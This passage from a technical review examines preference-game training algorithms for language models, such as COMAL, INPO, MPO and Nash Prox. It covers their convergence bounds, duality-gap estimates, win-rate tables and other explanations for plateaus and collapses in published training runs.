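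The contraction theorem gives a bound at every round, but with COMAL's first β and the largest allowed step, the bound falls by only about one part in a million over three rounds. Methods that look ahead, such as Nash Mirror Prox, need about 750 updates to shrink their bound by a factor of e at the same β. Regularized mirror descent needs 3,000 times as many, but 750 updates is still about 40 times COMAL's 18 rounds.

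A stronger penalty makes the bound useful early. With β = 1/2 and η = 2/3, the bound falls to 58% of its starting value after three rounds and to 4% after 18. But the stronger penalty also limits how much the policy can improve. In the three-response game with reference (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the regularized equilibrium is about (0.18, 0.43, 0.39). An opponent that always plays c beats this policy 62% of the time and beats the reference 64% of the time.

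INPO has its own finite-time theorem, which permits very large steps. With INPO's β, its schedule uses steps of 400, 300 and 240 in the first three rounds, all above the 200 that Zhang and colleagues used in practice. The bound on the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium is at least

32/(β²(t + 1))

for the policy πₜ. After three rounds t is 4, and the bound is about 2.3 million nats. The untrained model is never more than 1/(2β) = 300 nats from that equilibrium, so the theorem adds nothing to what is known before training until about round 38,000.

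The classical bound for the average policy is informative much sooner. Let D be the KL divergence from the starting policy to some opponent. Against the uniform mixture of the first T policies of plain mirror descent, that opponent wins at most

1/2 + D/(ηT) + η/8

of the time. Three rounds produce four policies, counting the first. With the best step size, √(2D), the bound becomes 1/2 + √(D/8), and the excess over one half is exactly half of what Pinsker's inequality guarantees for the untrained model. An opponent at a distance of half a nat, for example, wins at most 75% of the time, where the bound for the untrained model is 100%.

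This guarantee covers only the mixture, which nobody deploys, and only against opponents close to the starting policy. An opponent that always plays a response with a starting probability of one in a million is 13.8 nats away, and even with the best step size, the bound on its win rate stays at 100% or more until the mixture contains 28 policies. The step size η must also be small, because once it reaches 4, the last term is at least 1/2 and the bound is 100% or more for every opponent.

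Solving the regularized game exactly would give a much stronger result. If π is the exact equilibrium with the starting policy as reference, an opponent at distance D beats it at most 1/2 + βD of the time. With COMAL's first β, the one-in-a-million opponent would win at most 50.9% of the time after a single change of reference. But no theorem bounds the error relative to the exact solution that remains after COMAL's six rounds with η = 500.

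## What published training runs show

Papers usually track a training run by its win rate against one or more fixed models. This win rate can rise, flatten or fall for reasons unrelated to the preference game. Win rates between different rounds of the same run, and the win rate of a model trained to beat the final policy, are more informative about equilibrium.

### Win rates against fixed models

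If a fixed opponent μ beats the policy π with probability P(μ beats π), then

DualGap(π) ≥ 2 · P(μ beats π) − 1.

This bound is useful only if the policy loses to μ more than half the time. When the policy beats μ 94% of the time, the right-hand side is −0.88, which tells us nothing new because the gap is never negative. Averaging over several opponents has the same limitation, because the average is the win rate against a mixture of them.

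A flat win-rate curve does not show convergence either. In the three-response game, every policy wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium, so the win rate against it stays flat even while the policy cycles.

Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show that win rate against the starting model is a poor indicator of which trained model is better. The same judge that labelled the training data decided these comparisons.

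| Checkpoint | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against COMAL |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO, round 6 | 94.2% | 39.8% |
| IPO, one pass | 93.0% | 21.6% |
| INPO, round 6 | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| DPO, one pass | 92.4% | 21.4% |
| COMAL, round 18 | 90.4% | 50% |

COMAL has the lowest win rate against the starting model, yet it beats every other checkpoint. Each win rate is a whole number of wins divided by 805, the number of instructions in AlpacaEval, so each instruction apparently counted as one win or one loss. A win rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

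The head-to-head results give lower bounds on the duality gap for some checkpoints. COMAL beats INPO's checkpoint 64.2% of the time, so INPO's checkpoint has a gap of at least 0.28 in the game scored this way. None of the other checkpoints beats COMAL, so these results give no positive lower bound on COMAL's gap, though results against a stronger opponent might.

### Win rates between rounds

A cross-round matrix lists how often each round's checkpoint beats every other round's. Each checkpoint beats all the earlier ones if a run improves steadily, but in a run that cycles, a checkpoint can beat recent ones and lose to an older one. The round-4 policy does this in the three-response game with exact updates at COMAL's first setting.

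A cycle among checkpoints does not prove that the judge's preferences cycle. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of coding, writing and history questions, and the judge ranks the answers from rounds 1, 2 and 3 as follows, from best to worst:

- coding: 3, 2, 1
- writing: 2, 1, 3
- history: 1, 3, 2

Round 3 can beat round 2 on two thirds of the questions, round 2 can beat round 1 on two thirds, and round 1 can beat round 3 on two thirds, even when no single question has a preference cycle. This can happen when the model improves on some subjects while getting worse on others. Sampling several answers per question and computing a separate matrix of win rates between rounds for each question would help distinguish this case from cycles within single questions.

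Zhou and colleagues compared checkpoints from different algorithms but not checkpoints from the same algorithm. They judged that covering all 1,770 pairs of their 60 checkpoints would take too many comparisons. Comparing one algorithm's ten epochs with each other would involve only 45 pairs, or 45,000 comparisons at their rate of 1,000 per pair. Their published results took roughly 120,000.

Computing the matrix for COMAL's main runs would take almost no extra computation. The two reward models score each response separately, so scoring the 805 answers from each of 18 rounds is enough to compare every pair of rounds. Liu and colleagues already needed those scores for their training curves.

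Their tables compare algorithms, but one entry comes close to comparing different rounds of the same algorithm. On Llama, COMAL's first six rounds use the same loss, step size and reference policy as INPO's, so INPO's round-6 checkpoint is equivalent to COMAL's, apart from any randomness between runs. COMAL's final policy beats that checkpoint 64.2% of the time, although the win rate against the starting model fell from 92.9% to 90.4% between the two.

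### Trained exploiters

Training an exploiter against a policy π is an ordinary optimization problem, because π no longer changes. The reward for a response y is its win rate against π. If the exploiter wins a fraction w of comparisons on new prompts, the duality gap of π is at least 2w − 1. For the regularized game, the bound also has to account for the penalties:

DualGap_β(π) ≥ 2w − 1 − 2β [KL(exploiter ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

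An exploiter that fails to win may have had too little training, so the result has to be reported with the training budget. Repeating the test at several rounds with the same budget would be more informative, because later policies should become harder to beat if the run is converging, but not if it is circling the equilibrium at a constant distance.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report training an exploiter against a final language model. Self-play does produce weak exploiters, because each round trains a policy to beat its predecessor. In MPO, this closely resembles training an exploiter, since the opponent stays frozen for a whole round. But these checkpoints only bound the gaps of earlier policies, because no later round trains a policy against the final one.

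A developer can also build an exploiter without any training, by sampling five responses from π and returning the one the judge ranks highest. If the judge puts all responses in a strict order and each comparison counts as a win or a loss, the best of five beats a new sample from π five times out of six, so the duality gap is at least 0.67. COMAL's judge ranks responses in this way, so the bound applies to COMAL's final policy, provided that the policy samples answers as it did in training and rarely produces ties. A policy can therefore beat those trained by every rival algorithm and still be far from equilibrium. The bound would be smaller if comparisons were scored with preference probabilities instead of wins and losses, because close pairs would count as near ties.

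### The collapse at round seven

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Iterative IPO and INPO both improved for six rounds at a step size of η = 500, then deteriorated rapidly at round 7. Both algorithms remained stable for all 18 rounds on Qwen2.5-7B with the same settings.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama was harder to update because its developers had already post-trained it extensively. The Qwen model had received only supervised fine-tuning. Their explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, and the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

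Cycling in the preference game probably didn't cause the collapse, because the judge's majority preferences contain no cycles. Exploiting the judge doesn't directly explain the collapse either, because the same judge scores the checkpoints, so a policy that had learned to exploit it should keep winning. The policy could still have learned exploits that work only on the training prompts.

Round 7 is also the first round in which prompts repeat. Repeated prompts did not cause a collapse in the other runs, Qwen at η = 500 and Llama at η = 10, but combined with the η used in this Llama run, they may have. Training on new prompts in round 7, with everything else unchanged, would test this.

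Large steps can also make a model worse without repeated passes. In the comparison of INPO with DENPO, which used the same Llama model, the model trained with INPO was worse than the starting model within three rounds at the largest step size.

One possible mechanism is the 250-nat target, which trains the network to make losing answers much less likely. Because the same weights determine the probabilities of all answers, this can make good answers less likely too. The log-probabilities of winning answers would show whether this happened.

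COMAL avoided the collapse, but on Llama it both replaced the reference policy and lowered the step size η from 500 to 10 after round 6. Either change could have kept it stable. Iterative IPO with η = 10 throughout was also stable, and after 18 rounds it was about as good as iterative IPO's best checkpoint at η = 500. COMAL beat the η = 10 run 63% of the time, but COMAL had used η = 500 for its first six rounds. Running iterative IPO with the same change in η would show how much of COMAL's advantage comes from this schedule.

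The Qwen runs provide a cleaner comparison because η stayed at 500 for every algorithm. In these runs, COMAL differed from INPO only in replacing its reference policy every six rounds. COMAL's final checkpoint beat INPO's best checkpoint 57.9% of the time and iterative IPO's best 56.9% of the time. Both win rates are about four standard errors above 50%, but these standard errors don't account for differences between training runs.

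Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that a fixed reference policy limits how far the model can improve, while replacing the reference every round makes training unstable. The Qwen results fit the first claim but give less support to the second, since iterative IPO replaced its reference every round and remained stable.

### Slow decline and longer answers

In the longest run, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for 42 rounds for the 2024 version of their paper, using a judge that compares two responses directly. Unlike the judge in the later runs, this one could have cyclic preferences, so a cycle remains a possible explanation.

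Iterative IPO improved fastest at first. After the first pass through the prompts, it began to fall behind while its answers quickly grew longer. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the algorithm is inherently unstable. It could also be that the judge favoured longer answers early in training, and the model kept lengthening its answers until they were too long. Comparing answers of similar length would help to distinguish these explanations.

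INPO with η = 500 made little progress between rounds 12 and 24. Its win rate began to fall after round 30 with both step sizes that Liu and colleagues tried. They suspect INPO had started "to converge and/or overfit". COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass.

The paper compares both the best and the last checkpoint of each run against a set of opponents. Three opponents are the same in both comparisons, so the change in win rate against them shows how much quality a run lost after its peak.

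| Run | Against the starting model | Against DPO | Against IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, η = 100 | 77.0% → 70.4% | 69.8% → 63.0% | 67.8% → 61.6% |
| INPO, η = 500 | 73.7% → 68.6% | 66.2% → 61.1% | 66.5% → 59.9% |
| COMAL | 74.5% → 74.5% | 70.6% → 67.8% | 68.8% → 65.1% |

INPO lost five to seven points against all three opponents. Convergence would explain a plateau but not these losses. A cycling policy could get worse against one opponent, but it would tend to improve against another. Overfitting or a general loss of quality fits the results better, although the three opponents may be too similar to reveal a cycle.

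COMAL also declined against two of the three opponents, but by less. Its best checkpoint won 413 of 805 comparisons (51.3%) with INPO's best at η = 500, which is within chance of a tie, but at the end of training COMAL won 56.8%. The evidence for COMAL in this run is therefore mainly that it kept more of its gains. As in the Llama runs, COMAL had both replaced its reference policy and reduced its step size, this time from 500 to 100.

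### Steady gains over three rounds

MPO's safety experiment shows improvement in every round. Wang and colleagues evaluated its answers with two models that had not supplied the training labels. A published cost model, which gives safer answers lower costs, scored them, and GPT-4o compared them with the starting model's answers.

| Policy | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Cost, HH-Harmless prompts | GPT-4o: win / tie / loss |
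|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 52% / 27% / 22% |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 70% / 19% / 11% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 80% / 11% / 10% |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30% / 54% / 16% |

Two outside judges agree, so the gains probably don't come only from exploiting the training judge. The cost on the first dataset fell by 10.1, then 5.2, then 2.4, with each drop about half the one before. A policy approaching an equilibrium could produce these numbers, but so could any training process with diminishing returns. The cost also measures each answer separately, without an opponent, so it can't be used to calculate a duality gap. Three rounds are also too few to rule out cycling, since a policy can improve steadily for that long and later return to its starting point.

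The version without self-play used the same number of prompts but ended up about as safe as round 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its opponent, and that self-play is necessary to prevent degradation. It may instead have stopped improving, because a policy that already beats a fixed opponent on most prompts has little room to increase its reward. A policy overfitted to beating the starting model should also do well against that model, but GPT-4o preferred the trained policy in only 30% of comparisons and judged 54% to be ties. The trained policy was still much safer than the starting model. Comparing it with both the starting model and the round-1 policy, using the training judge, would help to decide between the two explanations.

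Keeping the reference policy fixed also gave clearly worse results than replacing it every round. Wang and colleagues see this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium. But once the other version has replaced its reference for the first time, the fixed reference also holds its model closer to the starting point, which would slow safety gains over three rounds whether or not either version was near its equilibrium.

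In the general-ability experiment, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.75 after one round and reached 33.95 after four. These benchmarks test abilities such as mathematics and instruction following, not preferences, so their scores could level off while the model is still improving in the preference game.

The best-known results for INPO and SPPO, both from 2024, are win rates against a fixed GPT-4 model. Zhang and colleagues reported that INPO, after three rounds, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 37.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. SPPO reached 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 from a different starting model. These scores show that the models became better at answering the benchmark prompts. They give no useful bound on the duality gap, because a win rate of 42.6% against GPT-4 shows only that the gap is at least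 about 0.15, and length adjustment makes even that figure approximate.

### Plateaus and the choice of checkpoint

Zhou and colleagues trained six algorithms for ten epochs each and measured every checkpoint against the starting model. They then picked the two best epochs of each algorithm for head-to-head comparisons. The last column below shows how often EGPO's best epoch beat the best epoch of each of the other algorithms.

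| Algorithm | Epoch 1 | Best epoch | Epoch 10 | EGPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 62.5% | 77.4% (epoch 8) | 75.2% | – |
| Nash-MD, IPO loss | 56.7% | 72.9% (epoch 10) | 72.9% | 54.2% |
| Regularized mirror descent, IPO loss | 55.5% | 72.8% (epoch 6) | 70.7% | 57.2% |
| MPO | 57.7% | 71.9% (epoch 7) | 66.3% | 52.1% |
| Online IPO | 54.7% | 66.8% (epoch 6) | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| Nash-MD, policy gradient | 53.3% | 55.2% (epoch 4) | 53.1% | 73.6% |

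EGPO won every comparison, but these comparisons don't test last-iterate convergence, which concerns the final policy. Only Nash-MD with the IPO loss reached its best result in the last epoch. When both were measured against the starting model, it trailed EGPO by 4.5 points at their best epochs and by 2.3 points at the end. MPO's deficit grew from 5.5 points to 8.9.

Picking the best of several checkpoints also inflates the measured result. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest measurement will be, on average, about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. With the 1,000 comparisons that Zhou and colleagues made per checkpoint, this could inflate the result by as much as about 2.4 points, assuming the comparisons are independent. Choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts and evaluating it on another avoids this problem.

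Most of the algorithms improved quickly and then levelled off. The plateau could simply reflect the learning rate, which fell steadily after a short warmup until the end of training. With a linear decline, the first half of the run accounts for three quarters of the total learning rate, ignoring the warmup. Even a policy that was circling would therefore slow down and stop somewhere on its path. Continuing training at the earlier, higher rate could show whether the policy had converged or only slowed down.

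MPO stayed between 57% and 59% for six epochs, jumped to 71.9% in the seventh, and then fell back to 66.3%. The jump is too large to be sampling noise. It may have followed one of MPO's periodic replacements of its opponent and reference policy, but Zhou and colleagues do not include the timing of these replacements in the settings they list.

They also see evidence of non-transitive preferences in these results. MPO's selected checkpoints did slightly worse than Nash-MD's against the starting model, but beat Nash-MD's in direct comparisons by up to 53.6% to 46.4%. This is not a preference cycle, because MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the starting model.

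A judge with transitive preferences can produce the same pattern. Suppose the starting model's answers always score 0, Nash-MD's always score 1, and MPO's score 2 in 60% of cases and −1 in the rest. If the higher score always wins, MPO beats both Nash-MD and the starting model 60% of the time, but Nash-MD beats the starting model every time. The result therefore shows that one score per policy is not enough to predict win rates, though one score per response may still be enough.

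### Comparisons under a different judge

Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with labels from a 2-billion-parameter judge, then used a separate 27-billion-parameter judge to compare the final policies. Nash Prox beat Online IPO 56.3% of the time and Online DPO 53.4% of the time, with 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 points.

The three algorithms had almost the same win rate against the starting model, 93% to 94%. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that Nash Prox's extra penalty, which keeps the model close to a slowly moving target, can be valuable, and the result against Online IPO supports this. But that result doesn't show that the penalty works by damping rotation in the game, because limiting sudden changes can also help ordinary training.

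The Online DPO result is a reason for caution about synthetic tests. Online DPO diverged in Tiapkin and colleagues' simulated game, but with a language model it beat Online IPO 52.8% of the time. A single score per response could not represent the simulated preferences well, whereas the language-model judge's preferences may rarely have formed cycles among the responses it saw. Training may also have ended before any divergence became visible. Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO and Nash-MD out of the language-model comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours. The instability they found in simulations of EGPO therefore remains untested in this setting.

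For COMAL, changing the judge makes a large difference. GPT-4 judged the same checkpoints on two benchmarks, each time against a fixed opponent.

| Checkpoint | AlpacaEval, Llama | Arena-Hard, Llama | AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 | Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 50.6 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 64.5 |
| INPO | 51.6 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| COMAL | 53.5 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 63.0 |

Iterative IPO does best in three of the four columns, and COMAL does best in one. Liu and colleagues point out that they used iterative IPO's best checkpoint and COMAL's last, and that a benchmark with one fixed opponent does not measure what COMAL optimizes. Both objections are fair, but some of COMAL's advantage under the training judge may also come from features that do not help when GPT-4 is the judge. Having GPT-4 compare COMAL directly with iterative IPO would remove the fixed opponent and show whether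 COMAL's advantage depends on the judge.

### Other explanations for the same curves

Each common pattern has at least one explanation in terms of the game and several others.

| Pattern | Explanation from the game | Other explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | The policy is approaching equilibrium or is on the first part of a cycle | Judge exploitation, longer answers, a weak starting model | Exploiters at several rounds; a second judge with length control |
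| Plateau | The policy is near equilibrium or circling it | A falling learning rate, a strong KL penalty, good answers that sampling never finds | More training at a higher learning rate; an exploiter |
| Collapse | Steps are too large and the policy spirals outward | Overfitting to repeated prompts, lost probability on good answers, runaway length | New prompts; smaller steps; answer lengths and log-probabilities |
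| Alternation | The policy is moving around a preference cycle | Evaluation noise, forgetting some kinds of prompt while learning others | Cross-round win rates for each prompt; repeated runs |

Differences between random seeds could contribute to any of these patterns. Confidence intervals like those for Nash Prox describe uncertainty about two particular trained models, not about whether the same algorithm would win again after retraining. The collapse on Llama is less likely to be due to a single seed because two algorithms collapsed in the same round, although both trained on the same prompts.

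The win rates by epoch that Zhou and colleagues published do not clearly alternate. The nearest example is Online IPO, whose win rate went from 66.8% to 63.3% and back to 66.2% in epochs 6 to 8. With 1,000 independent comparisons per checkpoint, the difference between two epochs has a standard error of up to 2.2 points. The six runs contain 54 changes from one epoch to the next, and at that level of noise, about six of them would be at least as large as this 3.5-point drop by chance alone.
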